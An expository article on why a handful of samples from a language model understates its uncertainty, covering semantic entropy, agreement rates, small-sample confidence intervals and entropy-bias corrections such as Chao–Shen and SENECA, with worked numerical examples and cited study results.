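# When repeated samples from a language model understate its uncertainty

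## What does sampling a language model several times measure?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text piece by piece, partly at random, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. Developers often gauge a model's reliability by asking it a question several times and checking how far the answers agree. They assume that an answer the model keeps repeating is probably right, and that scattered answers suggest guessing. The check needs only the text of the answers, so it works even for the many commercial models whose interfaces hide their internal numbers. But agreement can make a model look more certain than its accuracy justifies.

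### From tokens to countable answers

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and what it has written so far. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the response is complete. For a question about the capital of France, a model might assign a probability of 0.5 to opening with "Paris" and 0.4 to opening with "It's", and the probabilities of later tokens depend on which opening is drawn. The probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

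The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the token probabilities before each draw. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely token and repeated runs are nearly identical, so researchers who want to see the variation sample at a higher temperature. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, drew ten responses per question at temperature 1 to see the spread, and one more at 0.1, which they treated as the model's actual answer and graded as right or wrong.

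Free-text responses rarely match word for word, so they have to be grouped by meaning before answers can be counted. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital is Paris" are all the same answer. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) groups responses by semantic clustering, which puts two responses in the same cluster only if each implies the other when both are read as replies to the question. (Without the question, the word "Paris" implies nothing about France.) A small classifier judges whether one response implies another. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 responses by hand and found that the classifier was right 92.7% of the time on TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions, and 95.5% on CoQA, a collection of conversational questions about passages.

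There are other ways to group responses by meaning. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) used a second language model to reduce each response to a short standard answer. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran and Baskarakurukkal, 2026) grouped responses by their embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts of similar meaning close together. For multiple-choice letters or the final number in a maths problem, matching the strings is usually enough.

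Clustering errors can raise or lower the measured uncertainty. Farquhar and colleagues asked the model LLaMA 2 Chat 70B when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some responses gave 1 October 1998 and another gave only the year. The procedure put them in different clusters, which raised the measured uncertainty even though the answers were consistent. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, point out that two responses can have similar embeddings and still conflict on a date or a quantity. Putting such responses in one cluster hides the disagreement and lowers the measured uncertainty.

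A model's answer distribution for a question is the set of probabilities with which it gives each distinct answer at fixed settings, under some rule for which responses count as the same answer. The probability of an answer is the sum of the probabilities of all the responses that express it, whatever reasoning they contain. Nobody can list all those responses, so the distribution has to be estimated from a handful of samples.

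### Agreement rate and semantic entropy

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) uses the example question "What city was Zeus the patron god of?" Suppose ten sampled responses fall into three clusters, with seven for Olympia, two for Corinth and one for Athens. The agreement rate, which many papers call self-consistency, is the share of samples that match the most common answer, in this case 0.7.

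Semantic entropy takes in all the clusters. Entropy is a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is, and for clusters with shares *p* it equals −Σ *p* ln *p*. For the ten responses about Zeus the sum is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. The value is zero when all ten responses mean the same and ln 10, about 2.30, when no two do. Some authors divide by that maximum to get a figure between 0 and 1, which for this example is 0.35. The two measures can part company. If the three stray responses had all named Corinth, the agreement rate would still be 0.7 but the entropy would drop to 0.61; with three different cities it would rise to 0.94.

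Answers have to be clustered by meaning before their entropy is calculated. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with a model that gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy is 0.94 nats over the three strings but only 0.33 nats over the two meanings, which have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

The calculation for Zeus counted each response equally. The original form of semantic entropy weights responses by their likelihood under the model. Long responses have tiny probabilities because those probabilities are products of more factors, so Farquhar and colleagues correct for length by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They add up these values within each cluster, divide by the total over all clusters, and use the resulting shares in the same formula. If each Olympia response scores 0.9, each Corinth response 0.6 and the Athens response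 0.3, the cluster totals are 6.3, 1.2 and 0.3. The shares become 0.81, 0.15 and 0.04, and the entropy falls from 0.80 to 0.59. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the length correction has little theoretical justification, though it has had some success in practice.

Closed models often don't provide likelihoods. For these models, Farquhar and colleagues proposed discrete semantic entropy, which counts the samples in each cluster instead, and found that it performs about as well as the version that uses likelihoods. Both versions are still used. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which studies models that also take images as input, recommends cluster frequencies when likelihoods are unavailable.

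The agreement rate grew out of a method for getting better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had models write out 40 chains of reasoning for each problem and took the majority answer. This raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. They also found that the share of chains agreeing with the majority correlated strongly with accuracy, and suggested using it to estimate uncertainty. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues introduced in 2023, was designed for that purpose. A year later, Farquhar and colleagues developed it into a detector of what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that another sample might have given a different answer.

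Developers now build these scores into larger systems, which can decline to answer, look the matter up elsewhere, or hand it to a human expert when agreement is low. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) also considers sample budgets, where a program keeps drawing answers to a question only while they disagree. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) examines count-based semantic entropy as one of the signals for sending a query to another model. In all these uses, falsely high agreement does practical damage because it makes the system skip the extra check.

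### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good on one of two properties, calibration and discrimination, and useless on the other. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the model is right. A calibrated model is right on 70% of the questions where it shows 70% confidence. Discrimination is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly picked right answer has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

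Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 50 right. A confidence score that assigns 0.95 to every right answer and 0.90 to every wrong one has a perfect AUROC of 1, yet none of the answers scored 0.90 are right. A score that assigns 0.5 to all 100 answers is perfectly calibrated, since half of them are right, but it can't be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) observe in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* that earlier work on semantic measures mostly tested discrimination rather than calibration. Farquhar and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.79 for semantic entropy across 30 combinations of model and task, against 0.69 for entropy without clustering. On newer models, with five samples per question, Wang and Zhang measured an average of 0.76,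 and between 0.69 and 0.75 for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The score is therefore informative, though it misorders roughly one in four pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer. These figures don't show whether the model is overconfident, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and would stay the same if every score moved closer to certainty without changing order.

Calibration also needs a score on the scale of a probability. The agreement rate lies between 0 and 1, and users naturally read 0.9 as "90% sure". On a four-option question, however, the rate cannot fall below 0.25 if every sample picks one of the options. An entropy of 0.80 nats can't be read as a probability until someone fits a conversion from entropy to accuracy on questions with known answers.

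### What "too narrow" means

Sampling a model ten times can show how varied its answers to a question are. This spread is a property of the answer distribution and doesn't depend on which answer is right. Lin and colleagues reserve the word "uncertainty" for this spread, which belongs to the question as a whole. A wide spread doesn't necessarily mean the model is wrong. They give the example of asking when the Philadelphia Eagles won their latest Super Bowl. As of 2023, both 2017 and 2018 were defensible answers, because the game took place in February 2018 but closed the 2017 season. An estimate of the spread is too narrow when the entropy of the sample is lower than the entropy of the full answer distribution.

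More often the user wants to know how likely the chosen answer is to be right. Lin and colleagues call this the answer's "confidence". In the Zeus example, the entropy is 0.80 whichever city is chosen, but the confidence is 0.7 for Olympia and 0.1 for Athens. They found confidence to be the more reliable guide to whether a given response is correct. Here "too narrow" means overconfident, as when the agreement rate is 0.9 on a set of questions but the model gets only 70% of them right.

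When the answer is a number, the user may ask how far off it could be. Ten estimates of a bridge's length might run from 480 to 520 metres, but that range is not necessarily a reliable margin of error. If a method claims to produce 80% intervals, about 80% of them should contain the true value over many questions. If fewer do, the intervals are too narrow. Agreement rate and semantic entropy are poor measures of how far off a number could be, because they would count 499 and 501 metres as different answers. A model whose estimates differ by only a few metres could therefore show a low agreement rate and a high entropy.

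### Sampling error and model error

Samples can mislead because there are too few of them. A second batch of ten about Zeus might split 5, 3, 1 and 1, with a fourth city that did not appear in the first batch. The agreement rate would then be 0.5 and the entropy 1.17 nats, even though the model and its answer distribution had not changed. Sampling error is the difference between the samples and that full distribution. Entropy calculated from counts is a plug-in estimate, which treats the frequencies in the sample as the true probabilities, so answers that did not come up contribute nothing to it. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* that this estimate is too low on average at the usual sample sizes.

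The full distribution may itself be wrong. Model error is the gap between that distribution and the truth, and taking more samples does not reduce it. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method, semantic entropy, does not address cases where a model is confidently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. If every sample repeats the same mistake, the entropy is zero.

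The two gaps add up. Suppose the model's true probability of answering Olympia is 0.6, and it is right 45% of the time on questions where its favourite answer has that probability. A user who sees Olympia in seven of ten samples, and so takes it to have a 0.7 chance of being right, is too confident by 0.25. Sampling error accounts for 0.10 of this and model error for 0.15. Another thousand samples would remove nearly all of the sampling error but none of the model error. Only sampling error matters to a user who just wants to know how varied the answers are, but both errors affect estimates of the chance that an answer is right and of the margin of error on a number.

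Ding's data show that model error can be large even when sampling error is small. Students in a graduate course drew 50 samples per question from several of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in 2025, on difficult science and mathematics problems. The agreement rate weakly predicted whether the majority answer was right, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59 (1 would be a perfect match in order). On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options each, the largest model had an average agreement rate of 0.89, but its majority answer was right only 48% of the time. With 50 samples per question and four options, sampling error can explain little of that gap.

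## How far can a handful of samples understate the spread of answers?

Fifty samples show a model's answer distribution fairly clearly on a four-option question, but most uncertainty methods draw far fewer. *SENECA* (McCabe and Huang, 2026) reports that they usually draw around ten, partly because generating the responses and sorting them by meaning both take computing time. Some studies use five. With so few samples, all of them can easily give the same answer even though the model would often give a different one.

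### When every sample agrees

On each run, the model gives a particular answer, such as Olympia in the question about Zeus, with some probability *q*, which the user wants to know. Separate runs at the same settings are independent draws, so counting how often Olympia comes up is like counting heads from a coin of unknown bias. Statisticians turn such a count into a confidence interval, a range of plausible values for *q*. A 95% method should give a range that contains the true *q* in 95 of every 100 batches of runs. The percentage it actually achieves is its coverage.

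The usual textbook formula is the Wald interval,

*q̂* ± 1.96 √(*q̂*(1 − *q̂*)/*n*),

where *q̂* is the share of the *n* samples that gave the answer. The 1.96 comes from the normal (bell-shaped) curve, which has 95% of its area within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre. If five samples out of five agree, *q̂* is 1, the square root is zero and the interval runs from 1 to 1. Ten out of ten gives the same result. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) warns of the mirror-image case, in which an event never occurs in the sample and the formula implies that it never could. Anyone who reads an agreement rate of 1 as proof that the model always gives this answer makes the same mistake.

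When all *n* samples give the same answer, a better lower limit on that answer's probability, *q*, is the smallest value that would produce such a batch at least 5% of the time. The probability that all *n* samples give the answer is *q*ⁿ, so the exact one-sided 95% lower bound is the *q* that solves *q*ⁿ = 0.05. This bound is about 0.55 for five samples and 0.74 for ten. Five identical answers are therefore compatible with a model that gives some other answer about 45% of the time.

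If all *n* samples give the same answer, a shortcut called the rule of three puts the probability of any other answer at no more than 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The rule is accurate for about 30 samples or more. With ten samples, it gives a lower bound of 0.70 on the probability of the repeated answer, which is close to the exact figure, but with five it gives 0.40, which is much too low.

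The Wilson interval still uses the normal curve, but calculates the standard error separately for each candidate value of *q*, assuming that value is true. The interval includes every candidate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed share. For a unanimous batch, its lower limit is *n*/(*n* + 3.84).

| Samples, all agreeing | Wald lower limit | Wilson lower limit (two-sided 95%) | Exact lower bound (one-sided 95%) | Rule of three |
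|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

The Wilson and exact columns are not quite comparable, because the Wilson interval is two-sided, with a 2.5% error allowed at each end, while the exact bound is one-sided, with the whole 5% at the bottom. The exact two-sided interval, called Clopper–Pearson, has lower limits of 0.48 for five samples and 0.69 for ten. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend Wilson over Clopper–Pearson, which tends to be wider than necessary.

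Bowyer and colleagues studied benchmarks with few questions, but the same arithmetic applies to any series of yes-or-no outcomes. They simulated datasets of 3, 10, 30 or 100 outcomes, with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. The Wald interval contained the true rate less often than stated at every size, and even with 100 outcomes its 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. Wilson intervals came close to the stated coverage at small sizes too, as did a simple Bayesian method that treats all values of *q* as equally likely beforehand. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, did poorly. It shows no uncertainty for a unanimous batch, because resampling ten identical answers only produces more identical answers.

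Those coverage figures are averages over all success rates, and the Wald interval does much worse when *q* is close to 1, which is where high agreement usually occurs. If *q* is 0.9, ten samples are unanimous 35% of the time. The Wald interval then shrinks to the single point 1 and misses the true value, so its coverage is only 65%, against 93% for Wilson. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) recommends Wilson intervals for repeated runs of a computer-operating agent on the same task, even with only three runs.

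Many samples must agree to establish that a model nearly always gives a particular answer. An exact lower bound of 0.9 on that answer's probability requires 29 unanimous samples, 0.95 requires 59, and 0.99 requires 299. Even these figures are slightly too low in practice, because they apply only when the user names the answer in advance, and people usually look at the batch and pick whichever answer came up most. A model that is evenly split between two answers gives five identical ones in 1 out of 16 batches of five, since either answer can repeat.

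### When the answers are numbers

Suppose a model gives five estimates of a bridge's length: 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520 metres. Their average is 500 and their standard deviation, *s*, is 15.8. If we use the normal curve to estimate the model's average over unlimited runs, the interval is 500 ± 1.96 × 15.8/√5, or 486 to 514 metres.

That interval is too narrow. The multiplier 1.96 would be right if the true standard deviation were known, but *s* is an estimate from the same five numbers. Bowyer and colleagues explain that theory justifies using *s* in its place only for large samples. If the model's estimates follow a normal curve, *s* falls below the true standard deviation in 59% of five-sample batches, and below half of it in 9%. A batch with a small *s* produces a narrow interval, which makes the estimate look more precise than it is.

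Student's *t* distribution allows for the uncertainty in *s* by using a larger multiplier. For five samples the multiplier is 2.776, which widens the interval to between 480 and 520 metres. An interval calculated with 1.96 instead contains the model's true average only about 88% of the time, not the intended 95%. With ten samples the correct multiplier is 2.262, and an interval calculated with 1.96 contains the true average about 92% of the time.

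The *t* interval gives a range for the model's average answer, and individual answers vary more widely. A sixth estimate has a one-in-three chance of falling outside the range of the first five, because all six are equally likely to be the highest and equally likely to be the lowest. With ten samples, the chance that the next one falls outside their range is 2 in 11, so the lowest and highest answers in a batch are a poor guide to how widely the model's answers can vary.

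The *t* interval also fails when all five numbers are identical, because *s* is then zero and the interval has no width. This can easily happen with language models, which often give round numbers. In that case, it is more sensible to treat the number as a category and use the bound for a unanimous batch. At 95% confidence, the model gives that number at least 55% of the time.

### Why the entropy comes out too low

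Small samples also understate entropy on average. Suppose a model gives each of two answers half the time, so the true entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If a user draws two samples, they match half the time, giving an estimated entropy of 0, and differ half the time, giving an estimate of 0.69. The average estimate is 0.35, half the true value, even though the estimated frequency of each answer is correct on average.

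This happens because each answer contributes −*p* ln *p* to the entropy, and this function is concave, meaning that its graph bends downwards like an arch. Sampling noise scatters the observed frequency around the true *p*, which lowers the average contribution. This follows from Jensen's inequality, which states that the average of a concave function is never higher than the function's value at the average. Arora, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions*, use the inequality to prove that the plug-in estimate cannot exceed the true entropy on average.

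They also derive the approximate size of the bias. The expected shortfall is exactly the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the observed frequencies *p̂* and the true probabilities *p*. This divergence is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and it is never negative. When the differences are small, it is roughly the sum of (*p̂* − *p*)²/2*p* over all the answers. The average of (*p̂* − *p*)² is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, so each answer adds (1 − *p*)/2*n* to the shortfall. Summed over *K* possible answers, this gives

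bias ≈ −(*K* − 1)/(2*n*).

The bias halves when the number of samples doubles, and it grows with *K*, the number of answers the model could give, including those that never appeared in the sample. Users rarely know *K*, so they usually can't remove the bias just by adding the formula's value to their estimate.

Consider a model with four equally likely answers, whose true entropy is ln 4, or 1.39 nats. Five samples can split in six ways:

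| Split of the five samples | Chance | Agreement rate | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.4% | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 5.9% | 0.8 | 0.50 |
| 3, 2 | 11.7% | 0.6 | 0.67 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 23.4% | 0.6 | 0.95 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 35.2% | 0.4 | 1.05 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 23.4% | 0.4 | 1.33 |

The entropies, weighted by their probabilities, average 1.01 nats, which is 0.37 below the true figure. The formula predicts a shortfall of only 0.30 because it is a first-order approximation, and the terms it leaves out still matter at *n* = 5. With ten samples, the average estimate rises to 1.22, and the shortfall of 0.17 is closer to the predicted 0.15.

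No batch of five can reach the true value here, because five samples don't divide evenly among four answers. The entropy measured from *n* samples also can't exceed ln *n*, which is 1.61 nats for five samples.

A small sample also inflates the agreement rate, which averages 0.50 in this example even though no single answer has a probability above 0.25. By chance, some answer usually comes up more often than the others, and the agreement rate is that answer's share of the samples.

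### Answers that never appear

Much of the lost entropy comes from answers that don't appear in the sample. An answer with probability *p* has probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ of not appearing in *n* samples. For an answer the model gives one time in ten, this probability is 59% with five samples, 35% with ten and 4% with thirty. In the example with four equally likely answers, 77% of five-sample batches lack at least one of them. The plug-in estimate assigns a missing answer's probability to the answers that did appear, which makes them look more common than they are.

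The missing mass is the total probability of the answers that did not appear in the samples. McCabe and Huang give its expected value after *n* samples as the sum of *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ over all possible answers, where *p* is each answer's probability. Suppose the model's true probabilities for Zeus's city are 0.6 for Olympia, 0.2 for Corinth, 0.1 for Athens and 0.05 for each of two others. The expected missing mass is then 0.21 with five samples and 0.12 with ten. The true entropy is 1.16 nats, but the plug-in estimate averages 0.77 with five samples and 0.94 with ten.

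Drawing another batch of samples doesn't necessarily reveal that an estimate is too low. McCabe and Huang ran simulations with ten draws from each of 72 distributions. When there were more possible answers than samples, the estimators with the least bias tended to vary the most from batch to batch, while the plug-in estimate was more biased but varied less. A user who draws a second batch of ten may get a similar figure and take it as confirmation, when both are too low.

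### How large the shortfall is in practice

Nobody knows a real model's true probabilities, so researchers have to compare small samples with large ones. McCabe and colleagues did this for five open-weight models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, including versions of Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. They used four sets of questions. HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 have one correct answer per question, and BioASQ has biomedical questions with up to 15 reference answers. They wrote the fourth set, POTATO, with help from GPT-4-turbo so that each question, such as one asking for a piece by Beethoven, would have many correct answers.

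For each question, the study calculated discrete semantic entropy from 5, 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 samples at temperature 1, then divided each result by a reference value, the likelihood-weighted semantic entropy of 100 samples. On average, the ratio was below 1 at the sample sizes normally used and rose towards 1 as the number of samples increased. The likelihood-weighted version was also too low with few samples. Likelihoods can only reweight the clusters that appeared, so missing clusters still contribute nothing to the estimate.

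The size of the error depended heavily on the questions. With ten samples, the mean squared error of the plug-in estimate ranged from 0.09 to 0.68 across the five models on HotpotQA, and from 1.64 to 2.04 on BioASQ. Taking square roots gives a typical error of 0.3 to 0.8 on HotpotQA and 1.3 to 1.4 on BioASQ. By comparison, four equally likely answers have an entropy of 1.39 nats, or 2 bits. Gemma-3-12B had by far the smallest error on HotpotQA, but its mean squared error on BioASQ was 1.79, larger than that of two other models, so an estimate that is accurate for a model on one kind of question may not be on another. Squared error also includes random variation between batches, so these figures don't measure underestimation alone, though McCabe and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work showing that bias accounts for most of the error.

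The main weakness of the comparison is that the reference is itself an estimate. McCabe and colleagues defend the reference by showing that successive groups of ten samples changed the estimated distribution less and less, and that the changes had levelled off well before the hundredth sample. This makes a large remaining error unlikely for most questions, but it can't rule out a long tail of rare answers. An answer with a probability of 0.01 has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples. The reference is also a plug-in estimate, so any error from having only 100 samples would tend to make it too low, and the real shortfall would then be larger than the measured one.

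The average ratios also exclude questions on which all 100 samples meant the same thing, because the reference there is zero. When a model gives the same answer to a question every time, five samples measure the spread as well as 100 do.

Computer code allows far more variety than a trivia answer. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation*, Dai, Liang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write programs for 175 competition problems at temperature 1. They counted two programs as the same answer if they behaved the same way on a set of test inputs. The average semantic entropy was 1.22 with 5 samples and 2.23 with 30, so the five-sample estimate was only 55% of the thirty-sample one. Entropy kept rising beyond 30 samples, but much more slowly, and Dai and colleagues chose 30 as a compromise between precision and cost.

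The bias formula predicts that the entropy estimate will grow more slowly as samples are added. The bias shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, so going from 5 samples to 30 removes about five-sixths of it, and another 20 samples remove little more. When the curve flattens, extra samples are adding little, but the estimate may still be below the true entropy.

Rare answers can matter in code because the correct program may be one of them. On one problem from Dai and colleagues, GPT-4o had a probability of about 0.07 of writing a correct program and 0.23 of writing its most common wrong one. Five samples would miss the correct program 70% of the time, and thirty would still miss it 11% of the time.

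### What the interval covers

The comparison with ordinary small-sample statistics fails because a user who counts agreement defines success differently. Bowyer and colleagues' intervals apply to a model's accuracy because someone marks each answer against a key before counting. A user counting agreement has no key, and treats a sample as a success if it gives the same answer as the others. A correct 95% interval then covers how often the model gives that answer, whether or not the answer is true.

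Suppose a model names the wrong city with probability 0.98, and it does so in 100 samples in a row. The exact lower bound of 0.97 is correct for the probability that the model names this city, but it doesn't measure whether the city is right.

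## Which corrections recover the answers that a small sample misses?

Several corrections for language models come from ecologists' methods for estimating how many species a sample missed. Some corrections recalculate the entropy from the counts of sampled answers. Others use the model's token probabilities or an assumption about how many answers exist, and a few change how the model samples its responses.

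### Estimating the missing mass

In 1953 the statistician I. J. Good published an estimator of the missing mass, now known as Good–Turing. It divides *f*₁, the number of answers that appear exactly once in the sample (singletons), by the sample size *n*. The batch about Zeus split 7, 2 and 1 between Olympia, Corinth and Athens. Athens is the only singleton, so the estimated missing mass is 1/10.

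The reasoning is to leave out each of the ten responses in turn and check whether its answer appears among the other nine. If it doesn't, that answer would have been new to someone who had seen only those nine. This happens in one of the ten tries, because only the one singleton has no match. The missing mass is the probability that the next response will give a new answer, so this rate is a natural estimate of it.

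The probability that a given response has a particular answer of probability *p*, and that none of the other *n* − 1 responses match it, is *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. Summed over all answers, this gives the average Good–Turing estimate, which equals the expected missing mass after *n* − 1 samples. The estimate is therefore slightly too high on average for *n* samples, though McCabe and Huang note that this average excess is never more than 1/*n*. If the model's true probabilities are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, the average estimate from ten samples is 0.13, while the true average missing mass is 0.12.

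An estimate that is nearly right on average can still be wrong for most individual batches. Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1. In 39% of batches, ten samples split 9–1, and the Good–Turing estimate of the missing mass is 0.1 even though both answers have appeared and the true value is 0. In another 35%, all ten samples agree, and the estimate is 0 when the true value is 0.1. These errors roughly cancel over many batches, but a user with only one batch will usually get one of them.

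### The Chao–Shen estimator

Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen built an entropy estimator on Good–Turing in 2003, for measuring the diversity of species. It makes two changes to the plug-in calculation. It first multiplies each observed share *p̂* by the estimated coverage, 1 − *f*₁/*n*, to leave room for the answers that did not appear. Call the result *p̃*. It then divides each answer's contribution to the entropy by the probability that such an answer would appear in the sample at all:

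*Ĥ* = −Σ *p̃* ln *p̃* / (1 − (1 − *p̃*)ⁿ).

The division compensates for rare answers that stayed hidden. An answer with a probability of 0.09 appears in only 61% of ten-sample batches. When one does appear, the formula counts it 1/0.61 = 1.64 times, so that it also stands in for similar answers that did not. For the batch about Zeus, the coverage is 0.9 and the calculation runs as follows:

| City | Observed share | Scaled share *p̃* | −*p̃* ln *p̃* | Chance of appearing in ten samples | Contribution |
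|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympia | 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.291 | 1.000 | 0.291 |
| Corinth | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.309 | 0.863 | 0.358 |
| Athens | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.217 | 0.611 | 0.355 |

The contributions add up to 1.00 nats, compared with 0.80 for the plug-in estimate. Most of the increase comes from Athens, which appeared only once.

This dependence on singletons makes the estimates vary widely between batches. In the earlier example of a model with four equally likely answers, the true entropy is 1.39 nats. Over all possible batches of five samples, the plug-in estimate averages 1.01 and Chao–Shen averages 1.49, so the correction removes most of the bias but slightly overshoots. However, a batch that splits 2, 1, 1, 1 gives a Chao–Shen estimate of 2.28, while a 3–2 split gives 0.71. The standard deviation of the Chao–Shen estimate between batches is 0.51, compared with 0.24 for the plug-in estimate.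 Its typical (root-mean-square) error is also larger, at 0.52 compared with 0.44. If every answer in a batch is different, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula is undefined.

Chao–Shen makes no correction for unanimous batches, which are the ones that look most certain. A unanimous batch has no singletons, so its estimated coverage is 1 and its only answer has a scaled share of 1. Because ln 1 = 0, the entropy estimate is zero, the same as the plug-in estimate.

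### Estimating how many answers exist

McCabe and colleagues estimate how many distinct answers the model could give, which they call the semantic alphabet size. They define coverage as the share of those answers that have appeared, whereas Good–Turing coverage is the total probability of the answers that have appeared. If a model has five possible answers with probabilities 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, a sample containing only the first three covers 90% of the probability but 60% of the answers.

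McCabe and colleagues nevertheless use the Good–Turing figure for both. They estimate the total number of distinct answers as *k*/(1 − *f*₁/*n*), where *k* is the number seen so far. For the batch about Zeus, this gives 3/0.9 = 3.33. The formula would be correct if unseen answers were, on average, as likely as seen ones. They are usually rarer, so it usually underestimates the total.

They combine this figure with a second one, which Lin and colleagues proposed in 2023. The second method treats the responses as points in a network and links each pair with a strength equal to the average of the probabilities that each response implies the other. A standard calculation from the eigenvalues of the network's Laplacian matrix then gives a soft count of the groups. Three tight, unconnected groups give a count of about 3, and partial overlaps in meaning give fractions. The "hybrid" estimator uses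 the larger of the two counts, or only the network count if all the samples differ. It multiplies the observed shares by *k* divided by the chosen count and then applies the Chao–Shen formula. If the network count for the batch about Zeus were 4, the shares would shrink by a quarter and the entropy would be 1.05 nats.

McCabe and colleagues included Chao–Shen and the hybrid in their comparison of ten samples with 100. These are the mean squared errors, averaged over the five models:

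| Questions | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.89 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| POTATO | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.08 | 0.77 |

The hybrid had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of model and question set, and Chao–Shen beat the plug-in estimate in every one. The improvement was greatest on BioASQ, where the plug-in estimate was worst. Even there, the hybrid's typical error was about 0.9, the square root of 0.77.

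The hybrid can also overestimate entropy. On three POTATO questions, Gemma-3-12B nearly always gave the same answer, but its one rare alternative happened to appear among the first ten samples, and the hybrid estimate was about ten times too high. If a model gives a second answer 1% of the time, its true entropy is 0.06 nats. About one in ten batches of ten samples will include that answer. If it appears once, the plug-in estimate is 0.33 and the Chao–Shen estimate is 0.53, so the correction makes an overestimate worse.

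### Solving for a self-consistent missing mass

McCabe and Huang developed their estimator, SENECA, to depend less on singletons. It starts from the formula for the expected missing mass, Σ *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ. The true probabilities are unknown, so SENECA guesses a missing mass *m* and constructs a distribution to match. It multiplies the observed shares by 1 − *m* and divides *m* equally among an estimated number of unseen answers, *ν*. The expected missing mass of this distribution is

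(1 − *m*) Σ *p̂*(1 − (1 − *m*)*p̂*)ⁿ + *m*(1 − *m*/*ν*)ⁿ.

If the result equals the guess, SENECA uses the guess in place of *f*₁/*n* in the Chao–Shen formula. For the batch about Zeus, if there are two unseen cities, a guess of 0.12 gives 0.125, which is higher than the guess, and a guess of 0.13 gives 0.127, which is lower. The self-consistent missing mass is about 0.126, which gives an entropy of 1.01 nats. With only one unseen city, the missing mass would be 0.095 and the entropy 1.00 nats. The assumed number of unseen answers hardly changes the entropy in this example, and SENECA and Chao–Shen nearly agree.

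Their differences show up when there are many possible answers. McCabe and Huang's 72 simulated distributions came from eight families, including uniform distributions and ones with long tails, each with between 2 and 50 possible answers. They repeated the ten draws 1,000 times per distribution. These are the ranges of root-mean-square error across the eight families:

| Possible answers | Plug-in | Chao–Shen | SENECA |
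|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 0.33–0.37 | 0.25–0.33 | 0.25–0.33 |
| 20 to 50 | 0.81–1.39 | 0.57–0.74 | 0.49–0.60 |

SENECA had the lowest error of eight estimators in every family when there were more possible answers than samples. With ten or fewer possible answers, it was at most 11% worse than the best alternative. It also did best overall on 58 real collections of tropical insects, where McCabe and Huang could compare small samples with the full catch.

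They prove that when all the samples in a batch agree, the only self-consistent missing mass is zero, which makes the estimated entropy zero too. They give this as one reason why SENECA's advantage is smaller on real data than in the simulations.

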